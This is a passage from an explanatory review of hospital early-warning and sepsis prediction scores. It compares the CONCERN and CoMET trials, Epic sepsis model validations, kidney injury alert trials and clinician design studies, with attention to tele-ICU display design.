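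Chance differences between units could account for part of this result. The trial included tens of thousands of patients but randomised only 74 units, and the protocol describes units with 38 to 270 admissions a month. The trial also didn't count deaths after discharge, so shorter stays could have moved some deaths out of the figures, though the exclusion of hospice and palliative care patients makes this less of a concern. Still, the confidence interval is far from 1, so the result would be unlikely if the coloured circle had no effect.

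The rise in ICU transfers is the best sign that the display changed what staff did, even though it looks bad at first. If seeing a yellow circle leads a physician to take a nurse's worry seriously, some patients who would otherwise have stayed on the ward will go to the ICU. Liu advises hospitals to add ICU capacity before they adopt the system.

A follow-up study, *Influence of the CONCERN Early Warning System on Unanticipated ICU Transfers*, examined 1,013 encounters with an unplanned transfer. Patients from CONCERN units had lower mortality and shorter stays than those from other units. They may have reached the ICU in time to benefit. But extra transfers of milder cases could also have lowered the death rate, as extra sepsis diagnoses may have done at UCSD.

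A second analysis covered 54 patients who later developed sepsis and whose CONCERN level had changed before the transfer. The odds of death were lower when the transfer followed the change sooner, and every patient transferred more than 36 hours after the change died. The 36-hour cut-off should not become a rule, because the analysis included few patients and the researchers found the cut-off by looking at the results.

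It is harder to tell who was using the display. The researchers counted how often clinicians opened the detailed page, but this misses a physician who glances at a yellow circle and walks to the bedside. By this measure, use did not differ significantly between demographic groups of patients. The reduction in mortality was larger among patients whose primary language was not English. Perhaps staff are more likely to miss a problem when the patient can't easily describe it, and the circle made up for that.

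### When nurses know their charting counts

A score that depends on charting can change when charting habits change. In UCSF's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher who was not one of the trial's authors, says that these habits vary between hospitals, between units and between nurses on the same unit. On a busy shift, a nurse may take vital signs on time but enter them much later. The model's 12-hour window includes many late entries, but a late entry could still delay a change in the score's colour.

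Nurses may also chart differently once they know their entries are being counted. A nurse who can't get a physician to come might record an extra set of vital signs in the hope of turning the circle yellow. Gleason doesn't see this as a flaw, since it could mean that nurses had found a more effective way to show their worry. But if nurses did it routinely, yellow would mean very little. Conversely, a hospital that cut unnecessary charting to save nurses' time could turn patients green even though no one's condition had improved.

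There may also be a feedback loop. Suppose a circle turns yellow and the physician asks for vital signs every two hours instead of every four. The model treats the extra readings as a sign of worry, so the circle stays yellow or turns red. A tele-ICU nurse who phones to ask for another blood pressure could have the same effect. At Duke, a physician's own suspicion of sepsis could raise the score in a similar way. Comparing how often nurses charted on units with and without the display would show whether the loop occurred during the trial.

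The model seems to work outside the hospitals where it was developed. An independent team using the same approach predicted deterioration from charting patterns in records from 208 US hospitals in the eICU database. In a rural hospital, CONCERN agreed with expert chart review for 97% of 265 patients. Neither result shows how nurses' charting changes after years of seeing the score as a coloured circle on the screen.

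### Why the two trials may have differed

| | CoMET | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the score | Heart monitor, vital signs, laboratory results | Pattern and content of nurses' charting |
| Location | Ward monitors, web page, vital-sign record | Column in the patient list |
| Training | Over 50 sessions, online courses, coordinators on rounds | About 30 minutes, printed guides, trained colleagues |
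| Response | Suggested after a rise of 2 | Left to clinicians' judgement |
| Setting | One heart floor with 85 beds | 74 wards and ICUs in four hospitals |
| What was randomised | Groups of about six beds | Whole units |
| Main result | No difference in event-free hours | Fewer deaths, shorter stays |

Staff were free to ignore the score in both trials, so that freedom can't explain the difference, but it may have limited the benefit. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, where responding to a ward alert was also optional, staff reassessed or treated only 48% of the 2,906 flagged patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrest was about half as common among those patients as among the rest (1.06% against 2.07%). However, the study wasn't randomised, and some patients may have arrested before staff could reassess them, which would make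 responding look more effective than it was.

Training is an unlikely explanation too, because CoMET's staff apparently received more of it. And CoMET's predictions held up during the trial.

The evidence for contamination between the groups is much stronger. Patients in the CoMET trial moved between beds, and the same nurses cared for both groups. CONCERN's researchers randomised whole units partly to avoid this. If someone on a unit without CONCERN added the column to their own patient list, every circle was grey. Physicians who worked on several units could still have carried new habits between them, but that would have made CONCERN's effect look smaller. Contamination may therefore explain why CoMET showed no effect, but not why CONCERN's effect was so large.

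The CoMET trial was also much smaller. In the earlier study behind its ward models, about 1.6% of admissions ended in death. At that rate, the trial would have had around 165 deaths, or 82 in each group if the groups were equal. It would have had a fair chance of detecting a reduction as large as CONCERN's, or about 30 fewer deaths with the display. A 15% reduction, or 12 fewer deaths, would have been too small to distinguish from chance variation.

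This leaves the content of the scores and their place on the screen, and the trials offer only hints about whether either matters. Staff on a heart floor already have monitors and alarms, so CoMET's score, which is derived from the same signals, may tell them little new. CONCERN gives physicians information they rarely look up, in a list they already open. Either difference could matter, but the trials can't separate them because the two systems differ in both. Researchers could do so by randomly assigning wards to see one score or the other in the same column of the patient list.

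## Alerts in the health record: the Epic sepsis score and kidney injury warnings

Universities and hospital groups built most of the scores described so far, but many hospitals use the sepsis score that comes with their health record software. Epic Systems supplied health record software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems in 2021. Its sepsis score is perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026).

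Most studies of the Epic score measure how often it is right. Researchers have also run trials of kidney injury alerts. These alerts are nearly always right, so the trial results depend on what happens after an alert appears.

### The first version at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis score on about 405,000 patient encounters and told customers that its AUC was 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of only 0.63.

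The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the gap between claimed and measured accuracy. Epic had counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits vary. It had also set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official one and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

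At an alert threshold of 6, the score flagged 18% of all patients but missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 who had sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case. (Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model* gives 15, but the 12% rate implies about eight.) Staff who responded every time the score passed 6 would have needed 109 evaluations to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next four hours.

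The published figures also show how many of the flagged patients clinicians were already treating. In this table, some of the numbers are approximate because they come from a rounded percentage:

| Patients with sepsis | Antibiotics on time | Antibiotics late or never | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| Not flagged | about 1,025 | about 684 | 1,709 |
| Total | about 1,685 | about 867 | 2,552 |

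An alert could have most helped the 183 flagged patients who did not get antibiotics on time. They were 7% of all patients with sepsis and about 21% of those without timely antibiotics. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* mistakenly gives 7% as their share of the patients whom clinicians missed. The correct share, 21%, is better, but staff would still have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find one of the 183.

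Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and it can't explain the low AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the system to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

Later tests mostly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Two University of Michigan articles describe further limits. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the score did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024)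 reports that, in a study of 77,000 adults, the score looked accurate mainly when the researchers included predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. An alert at that stage is of little use to a physician who already suspects sepsis, and some of the phone calls at Duke drew the same complaint.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022. It uses many decision trees, and each health system can retrain it on its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

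The largest test so far comes from Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. One was Emory, whose hospitals were by then using Epic's model for sepsis alerts. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases:

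| Health system | AUC | Threshold | PPV per patient | Alerts per case within 12 hours | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 | 7.3 hours |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 | 10.3 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 | 1.9 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 | 4.2 hours |

The new model performed better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its PPV from 7% to 14%. The new model also depends less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers limited the analysis to scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures.

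The sites with the highest AUCs had the shortest warning times. Most sepsis at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department, where it is easier to detect but staff have less time to act. In a tele-ICU that covers several health systems, a nurse who saw only a score of 30 could easily misjudge it, because that score would set off an alert at Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. The display would need to show each hospital's threshold beside the score.

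These results exclude patients who developed sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the score until that result is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as misses would lower the share of cases the model caught there from 60% to 42%, though some were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

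Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the new model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. Its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, so it performed worst in the setting that tele-ICU staff monitor. AUCs for whole hospital stays ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first lactate order. This is a much larger drop than Wong and colleagues found, so it isn't settled how much earlier than clinicians the new model can detect sepsis.

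### Counting every alert

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays four days receives 384 scores. Most accuracy studies reduce these to one score per patient, usually the highest. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with one that judges the scores hour by hour. The study used 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area and the general version of the new model, without local tuning.

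| | One score per patient | Scores judged hour by hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The usual method overstates the model's accuracy partly because patients without sepsis go home sooner, which leaves little time for false alarms. Their median stay was under five hours, compared with nearly seven days for patients with sepsis. The hour-by-hour figures are closer to what a nurse experiences when deciding about each alert as it appears. Local tuning seems to help, because the model's AUC for sepsis within the next four hours was 0.75 to 0.86 at the sites in Wong and colleagues' study.

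Hospitals often mute an alert for several hours after it appears, as UC San Diego does once the nurse has responded. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alerts blocked later, correct ones. A long snooze on Emory's cards carries the same risk. The simulation probably overstates the harm, since a nurse who has examined a patient after the first alert may watch that patient more closely.

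The number of alerts can overwhelm staff who have no way to mute them. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) reports that Duke's pop-ups based on the National Early Warning Score appeared 175,357 times in a year at two hospitals, and that staff ignored most of them. The risk of ICU transfer or death did not change significantly at either hospital (hazard ratios 0.94 and 0.90, both with an upper confidence limit of 1.05).

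### The same score with a pharmacist

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the first Epic sepsis score in MetroHealth's emergency department. The trial ran from August to December 2019 and included 598 patients, who were randomly assigned to standard care with or without an alert. In the alert group, when the score was high enough, a flag appeared in the patient's record and the software notified the emergency department's pharmacist.

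| | Flag and pharmacist | Standard care | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |

Use of antibiotics and intravenous fluid did not differ between the groups, so the alert led to earlier treatment without noticeably increasing it. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports no significant difference in length of stay or hospital mortality.

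Tarabichi told Medical Xpress (2021) that other studies had tested the score "in isolation", which did not reflect how a hospital would use it. His objection is reasonable because an AUC doesn't measure what a pharmacist can do with a flag. A mediocre score may be worth having if its alerts reach someone who can speed up the next step. But a good response to alerts can't help patients the score never flags, who made up two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at Michigan.

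The study can't show that the pharmacist made the difference, because no group received the flag alone. Amusa and colleagues cite a review in which pharmacists' involvement was consistently associated with faster antibiotics, but the studies were observational. The contrast with Michigan is also weaker than it looks, because the Michigan study measured accuracy over whole hospital stays, while the MetroHealth study measured treatment in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict. MetroHealth was also the site where Epic's second version later had its highest AUC, so its patients may suit this kind of model.

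The gain in days out of hospital is surprisingly large for antibiotics that arrived 42 minutes sooner. Published estimates of the relative increase in the risk of death for each hour's delay include 4% and 9%. At those rates, 42 minutes would change the risk by only about 3% to 6%. The flag may also have improved other parts of care, but with 598 patients, chance could account for much of the difference. A larger trial at several hospitals, with a third group that received only the flag, would help to test both explanations.

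### Kidney injury alerts at six hospitals

Acute kidney injury, a sudden fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood, affects about 15% of hospital patients. Clinicians often overlook it because it causes no symptoms of its own. Staff detect it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. An alert only has to compare recent creatinine results with a fixed rule, so false alarms are rare. England's National Health Service has required hospital laboratories to have such alerts since 2015, according to *Care Bundle for Acute Kidney Injury in Cardiac Patients*.

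Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested an interruptive alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Only 11 of these patients appeared to have kidney injury because of laboratory errors. For half the patients, a pop-up appeared whenever someone authorized to write orders opened the chart. It offered to add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of low-risk tests. Clinicians who agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis did not see the alert again for 48 hours. For the other half, the software logged alerts without showing them. Counting both shown and silent alerts, patients averaged about 38 each, and a typical patient's alerts went to seven clinicians.

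For patients in the pop-up alert group, clinicians recorded kidney injury as a diagnosis more often (70%, compared with 63% in the other group) and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests. But the share of patients who died, needed dialysis or had worsening kidney injury within 14 days was 21.3% with the alert and 20.9% without it (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

Deaths followed a different pattern at the two hospitals that did not train physicians:

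| Died within 14 days | Alert | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 7.9% | 9.0% | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 15.6% | 8.6% | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients died in the alert group and 33 in the other. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk to 1.58, but it remained significant.

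Wilson and colleagues suspected that the alert had led clinicians to give too much fluid, which can build up in the lungs, but the patients' fluid orders and breathing did not account for the deaths. The patients' medications, the kind of clinician who saw the alert, and the number of other alerts did not explain them either. The remaining explanations are hard to test. Clinicians may have neglected something more urgent, or felt they had to act for fear of a lawsuit. Teaching hospitals may also have more safeguards against mistakes such as a wrong drug dose.

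The finding may also be due to chance. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. Deaths across all six were 8.9% in both groups, so the alert group's higher death rate at two hospitals was offset by a lower rate across the other four. Random variation often splits a null result this way. However, the death rate under usual care at the non-teaching hospitals matched their rate from two years before the trial, which suggests that the alert group's rate was unusual. Wilson and colleagues reasonably treat the finding as a hypothesis. It is still a good reason to monitor deaths at each hospital after switching on an alert, because the combined figures would have hidden this pattern.

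### Alerts that name a drug

Kidney alerts have also failed to reduce deaths in other trials. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes an earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania, which randomised 2,393 patients and found no difference in outcomes or in care. A British trial of 24,059 episodes of kidney injury found shorter hospital stays but no change in mortality.

Studies with weaker designs have reported better results for kidney injury alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults With Acute Kidney Injury* counts ten non-randomised studies, seven of which reported benefits for patients, while the three earlier randomised trials found less benefit or possible harm. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. The alerts were not associated with lower mortality, but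 they were associated with less worsening of kidney injury, more consultations with kidney specialists and more dialysis. The increase in dialysis could mean that patients got treatment they needed, or that closer attention led to unnecessary treatment.

The effect was weak partly because kidney injury has many causes and no general treatment. Wilson and colleagues say that their alert was largely informational and gave no patient-specific advice. It also did not go to nurses or pharmacists, who might have been well placed to use it.

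Their next trial limited the alert to patients already taking a drug that could harm the kidneys. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, by Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 randomised patients. MDedge's *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (2022) reports that clinicians stopped the drugs significantly more often and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. The change in prescribing supports the idea that an alert works better when it points to a decision the reader can make immediately. The better outcomes call for as much caution as the deaths at the non-teaching hospitals, since both findings come from only part of a trial.

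### Features of successful systems

Reviewers have pooled trials of many kinds of clinical decision support (CDS) to find out what the successful ones have in common. The best known of these reviews is by Kawamoto, Houlihan and colleagues (2005), *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*. It covers 70 studies, and nearly 70% of the systems improved clinical practice. Four features predicted success:

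- the system gave its advice automatically, as part of the normal workflow
- it recommended an action instead of only assessing the patient
- it gave the advice when and where the clinician made the decision
- a computer produced the advice

Of the 32 systems with all four features, 94% significantly improved practice, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Clinical Decision Support*. That works out to a success rate of about half for the other systems. A risk score on its own lacks the second feature, a recommendation, because a number such as "82" is only an assessment. The Yale kidney alert had the other three features and linked to tests, but it did not tell clinicians what to do for the particular patient.

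These four features were correlated with success across different systems. A hospital that fits advice into its workflow may also train its staff better or choose an easier problem, and either could explain the success. Kawamoto and colleagues found stronger evidence, from experiments that tested a feature directly, for three others: giving clinicians regular feedback on their performance, sharing the recommendations with patients, and asking clinicians to record a reason when they don't follow the advice. Only the last changes the alert itself. The answers clinicians can give on UC San Diego's sepsis alert are similar, although nobody has tested that alert with and without them.

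*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) concludes that combining clinical decision support with other strategies probably makes clinicians follow guidelines more closely, and that giving the advice directly to patients may also help. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate for every factor they examined.

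The 94% success rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvements. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, pooled controlled trials that did, covering 108 studies and about 1.2 million patients. Most systems achieved small to moderate improvements in care and small changes in patients' health, according to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's publication of the same title. The alert in the Yale trial clearly improved practice, raising recording of the diagnosis by seven percentage points, but patients were no healthier, so it could count as a success in a review of clinical practice but not in a review of patients' health.

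Low use probably explains part of the modest effect. Healthcare Economist summarises a 2022 review by Kouri and colleagues, which found that clinicians used CDS on average only 34.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). At that rate, a system that raised the share of patients receiving the right treatment by 15 percentage points when used would raise it by only about five points overall. Use was higher where developers had checked that the necessary patient data were available and accurate, and had addressed other obstacles to the change they wanted. Again, these are correlations. Only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported use, so the average may not represent the rest.

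Designers can't use any of these reviews to choose between a ranked list, a coloured circle and a pop-up for a particular score. Amusa and colleagues found that published studies often omit the alert threshold, how frequently the score updates and what the screen looks like, so reviewers have little to compare.

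## Design sessions with nurses and ICU clinicians: what they ask for

Developers who find little guidance in published trials can ask future users what they want from a screen. Emory's developers interviewed nurses before building their cards, and Duke's redesign began partly with a paper form that nurses kept beside the tablet. Several other teams have published what users said in design sessions. Most participants worked at the bedside, and none of these teams set out to recruit tele-ICU staff, so some requests suit a remote centre better than others.

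### Ways of involving users

Researchers can watch people work, ask them questions, design with them or test them on a prototype. Each method answers a different question:

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Interruptions, workarounds and the real order of tasks | Reactions to a screen that doesn't exist yet |
| Interviews and focus groups | Needs, worries and past experience | What people would do on a busy shift |
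| Participatory design, in which users help to shape the screen | Layouts that users find sensible | Whether those layouts lead to better decisions |
| Think-aloud testing, in which users do set tasks and voice their thoughts | Where people get stuck, and why | How the screen performs over months of use |
| Usability scales | How easy people find the screen | The cause of any difficulty |

The best-known usability scale, the System Usability Scale, turns a person's agreement with ten statements into a score from 0 to 100. Another questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, measures how demanding a task feels, including its mental effort and time pressure.

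Some teams combine several methods. *Evaluation of User Interface and Workflow Design* (Yuan, Finley and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that helped ward nurses in a Texas health system respond to sudden symptoms such as chest pain. Interviews with clinicians established that the tool could not tell a ward nurse to order a test or write a prescription, and that it had to produce a short summary for the nurse to read to a physician over the phone. Four experts then checked the first prototype against general design rules and found 83 violations. After the developers revised the tool, ten nurses completed all 30 simulated cases in an average of 111 seconds. Time pressure was the only burden that stood out. The nurses didn't try the same cases without the tool, so the study doesn't show whether it saved time.

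### An instability score at Pittsburgh

A University of Pittsburgh team began designing the screen for its score while it was still developing the model. The score predicts cardiorespiratory insufficiency, in which a patient's breathing or circulation can't meet the body's needs. The team held five online focus groups with 23 clinicians: 14 nurses, four nurse practitioners and five physicians, with a median of eight years' experience. The designers revised the screen between groups, so each group saw the latest version. Five themes came out of the discussions:

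- how the risk changes over time
- context, meaning the risk alongside vital signs and treatments
- how to evaluate, interpret and explain the score
- clinicians' own intuition about the patient
- how the screen would fit into the running of the unit

The designers changed the colours and scales, added clinical information and let users personalise thresholds. Scale matters because a rise in risk from 2% to 4% is almost invisible on an axis that runs to 100% but looks dramatic on one that stops at 5%. Clinical information helps staff interpret changes in risk. For example, a fall just after a patient receives fluid suggests that the fluid worked.

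Personal thresholds are riskier in a tele-ICU. If every user can set one, the remote nurse may see red while the bedside nurse sees yellow for the same patient, and they could spend the start of a call working out why. Setting one threshold per patient and showing it on both screens would avoid this.

Revising the screen after every group let each new group test the changes prompted by the previous group's comments. But no two groups judged the same design, so their comments can't be combined to show which version clinicians preferred.

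### Physicians and nurses on the same screen

The Pittsburgh team then wanted to hear from more people who prescribe treatment. Helman, Terry and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Multidisciplinary Clinical Users*, report six focus groups with 11 nurses, nine physicians and three advanced practice providers (nurse practitioners and physician assistants). Each of the two rounds had one group of nurses, one of prescribers and one that included both. Each group had two to five people.

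Participants saw a still image of the screen. The screen showed a risk score with a dotted line projecting the next half hour, graphs of vital signs, and coloured ribbons for three possible sources of trouble: fluid responsiveness, arterial tone and cardiac performance. A panel at the bottom recommended actions, which the finished system would update every five minutes.

Many participants disliked the action panel because they felt it threatened their professional judgement. They also struggled with the arrows on the ribbons, and one physician pointed out that nobody on a ward round asks about a patient's "arterial tone". For the second round, the designers moved the vital-sign graphs to the left, where people start reading, labelled the axes and removed some clutter. They also added the fluids and drugs the patient had received and the time of the last update, and let users collapse the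 recommendations and explanations.

Participants surprised the researchers by talking at length about patients' families, whom the moderator had never asked about. Relatives watch bedside monitors closely, and might lose trust in a nurse who doesn't follow a recommendation they can see on the screen. The designers responded by adding a way to black out the side of the display showing recommendations when it is used in patients' rooms. A remote centre has no visitors, so its staff could leave that side visible.

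Nurses were especially interested in using the screen to communicate. One said that new nurses are sometimes afraid to call for help, and that a visible risk would give them backup. The same nurse wanted clear rules on whether a nurse had to contact the physician when a recommendation appeared, and how quickly. Prescribers worried more than nurses that trainees would follow recommendations without thinking, although one nurse who worked with many new colleagues had the same fear.

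A physician with tele-ICU experience thought the score would be useful in that setting because remote staff are "scrounging for data points at a distance" and may not know the bedside team well. Another said a doctor covering many patients at night might check the forecast for problems the day team hadn't mentioned. These are only two opinions, but both describe a situation tele-ICU nurses face on every shift.

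### Trends, context and something to do

Hospital nurses in an earlier study also wanted to see a trend. In *Statistical Modeling Approaches and User-Centered Design for Nursing Decision Support Tools*, Jeffery (2017) held participatory design sessions with 20 bedside, charge and rapid response nurses about a tool to predict cardiac arrest. The nurses wanted the tool to "paint a picture" of the patient over time, support their autonomy and relate the probability to what they already believed. The main design idea was a graph of the predicted probability on which nurses could overlay the vital signs, laboratory results and treatments they chose.

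In three recent studies, researchers asked other clinicians similar questions. *Be Really Careful about That* (Butler, Doubleday and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with experienced physicians and nurses about prototypes that showed a deterioration score. *An Iterative, User-Centered Design of a Clinical Decision Support System* (Davidson, Ray and colleagues, 2025) describes co-design sessions in Florida for a system that uses cameras and wearable sensors to predict delirium (sudden confusion) and general deterioration. *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI & predictive analytics* (Barry, Purdue and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 hours spent over three days in a cardiothoracic ICU, which treats patients after heart and chest surgery.

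| Study | Participants | Nurses among them | What they saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helman and colleagues | 23 | 11 | Still image of an instability score |
| Butler and colleagues | 15 | 8, including nurse practitioners | Patient lists and single-patient pages |
| Davidson and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Mock-ups of risk scores and sensor data |
| Barry and colleagues | 14 | 7 | No prototype |

Trends came up in all four studies. A physician in the deterioration study said a high score would attract less attention if it was falling than if it was rising. The Florida clinicians reasoned that everyone in an ICU is at high risk, so a change in the score is more informative than its level. Both arguments support showing the change next to the score, as Emory's cards did. But sorting patients by change alone would be dangerous, because someone who has been gravely ill all day would move down the list.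 A falling score can also mislead if the model discounts old results, as UC San Diego's does.

Participants wanted context because single values had misled them before. One physician described a colleague who sent home a patient with an oxygen reading of 100%, not knowing that the patient was on supplemental oxygen. The emergency department later added the oxygen flow to its display. Another clinician liked the idea of greying out lab results older than 18 to 24 hours. The preferred trend length depended on the setting, and one physician suggested about 72 hours for an ICU and eight for an emergency department. A tele-ICU nurse who doesn't know the patient would probably want the longer view.

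The clinicians' other common request was for a link between the score and what to do about it. A nursing coordinator in the cardiothoracic unit asked, "What do I want to do about it?" The answer depends partly on which factors the screen displays. A physician told Butler and colleagues that nobody can change a patient's age, even if it accounts for 95% of the score. A nurse in the same study wanted to see a critically low potassium level because staff can correct it. Lists of top factors usually rank them by their effect on the score, but a designer could put the treatable ones first and group the fixed ones below.

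All ten Florida participants wanted the system inside the health record, and most expected to look at the scores only about once a day. That suits a physician on rounds, but a tele-ICU nurse working from a ranked list would have the scores open all shift.

### Percentages, colours and confidence intervals

Clinicians agree much less about how to express a risk. *Inpatient nurses' preferences and decisions with risk information visualization* (2023) compares four formats in three simulated cases. Six nurses preferred a probability, two a relative risk and two an absolute difference from a reference risk. None chose the number of people out of 100, even though "8%" and "8 out of 100" mean the same thing.

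The vote is only suggestive because so few nurses took part. If ten nurses chose at random among four formats, at least one format would get six or more votes about 8% of the time. When they saw probabilities, the nurses also agreed more with one another about what to do. This is useful in a team, but the published summary doesn't report whether the actions they agreed on were the right ones.

The nurses disliked confidence intervals and long text, but a surgeon in the cardiothoracic study wanted confidence intervals, sensitivity and specificity. One screen could serve both by showing the probability first and the statistics only after a click. Labels also need careful wording, because the 18 nurses Jeffery interviewed in an earlier part of the project used "probability", "risk" and "uncertainty" interchangeably.

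Colours are quicker to read than numbers, but their meaning depends partly on where they are used. Staff in the cardiothoracic unit called their alarms red, yellow and blue, with blue for the least serious. The Pittsburgh prototype used green for patients at no apparent risk. A physician told Butler and colleagues that a new scheme would be a problem if it clashed with the health record, because nobody would make the mental switch "in a stressful moment". A tele-ICU that covers several hospitals may have to deal with more than one scheme. Written labels such as "high" would help. *Cautiously optimistic*, a design study with children's critical care nurses in Malawi, gave the nurses colours, a score from 0 to 10, a percentage and descriptive text as examples to react to.

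### Thresholds and trust

In the cardiothoracic ICU, all 14 participants brought up alarm fatigue. One nurse estimated that 85% of alarms were false, but still had to check every one. When asked what confidence level the software should reach before alerting them, staff gave figures from 75% to almost 100%. An attending physician said he would ignore anything below "99.999999%".

No sepsis model described so far comes close to these figures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis and the software catches 12 of them. For three-quarters of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag only four of the other 980 patients, a specificity of 99.6%. For 99% to be correct, it can wrongly flag only about one in 8,000 patients without sepsis. A real model could probably reach such a PPV only by missing most cases.

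Clinicians' stated preferences about alert thresholds may not match their behavior. Nurses at UC San Diego answered nearly all their sepsis alerts, and clinicians in Kaiser's pilot agreed in advance to the workload their alerts would create, even though most alerts in both systems were probably false. Several of the Florida participants also preferred extra false alarms to missed cases. The cardiothoracic staff may have been imagining another loud bedside alarm. It would be better to ask remote nurses how many charts they are willing to review in a shift to find one patient who needs a call.

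Preferences about alerts also depend on who has to respond. The Florida attending physicians wanted alerts only for major changes, and one thought alerts about noise and light should go to the bedside nurse, which may be sensible because the nurse can dim the lights. But only one nurse took part in the study, so designers can learn much more from the sessions about which tasks physicians would like to delegate than about whether nurses have time to do them.

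Barry and colleagues also found that participants wanted conflicting things from a score. Participants saw little value in predictions of things they already knew, and the nursing coordinator wanted to see the software "out-think me", but they distrusted predictions that contradicted their own judgement. The clinicians interviewed about CONCERN were likewise more willing to trust a prediction that matched their own impression. Showing recent values and their times would at least give a nurse who disagrees with a score something to check.

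### Experience and the amount of explanation

More experienced clinicians in the Florida sessions tended to want the main risk factors without advice, so they could decide what to do themselves. Others wanted recommendations and guidelines. Some clinicians in the deterioration study were content to know whether a factor's contribution was moderate or high, and one wanted to study the details in their free time. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, most participants preferred short recommendations with links to the evidence, in alerts they could choose to open. Optional alerts are less annoying, but clinicians who have no reason to open them will miss the warning.

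Experienced staff often said that a score would help their junior colleagues most, and a newer nurse in the cardiothoracic unit agreed that it would help her. But many feared that beginners would trust it too much. Hiding the recommendation until a new nurse has recorded a first impression might reduce that risk, though it would add a step to every review. Tele-ICU nurses usually have years of bedside experience, so they may need less advice about treatment and more information about the particular patient.

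### A measured redesign in Berlin

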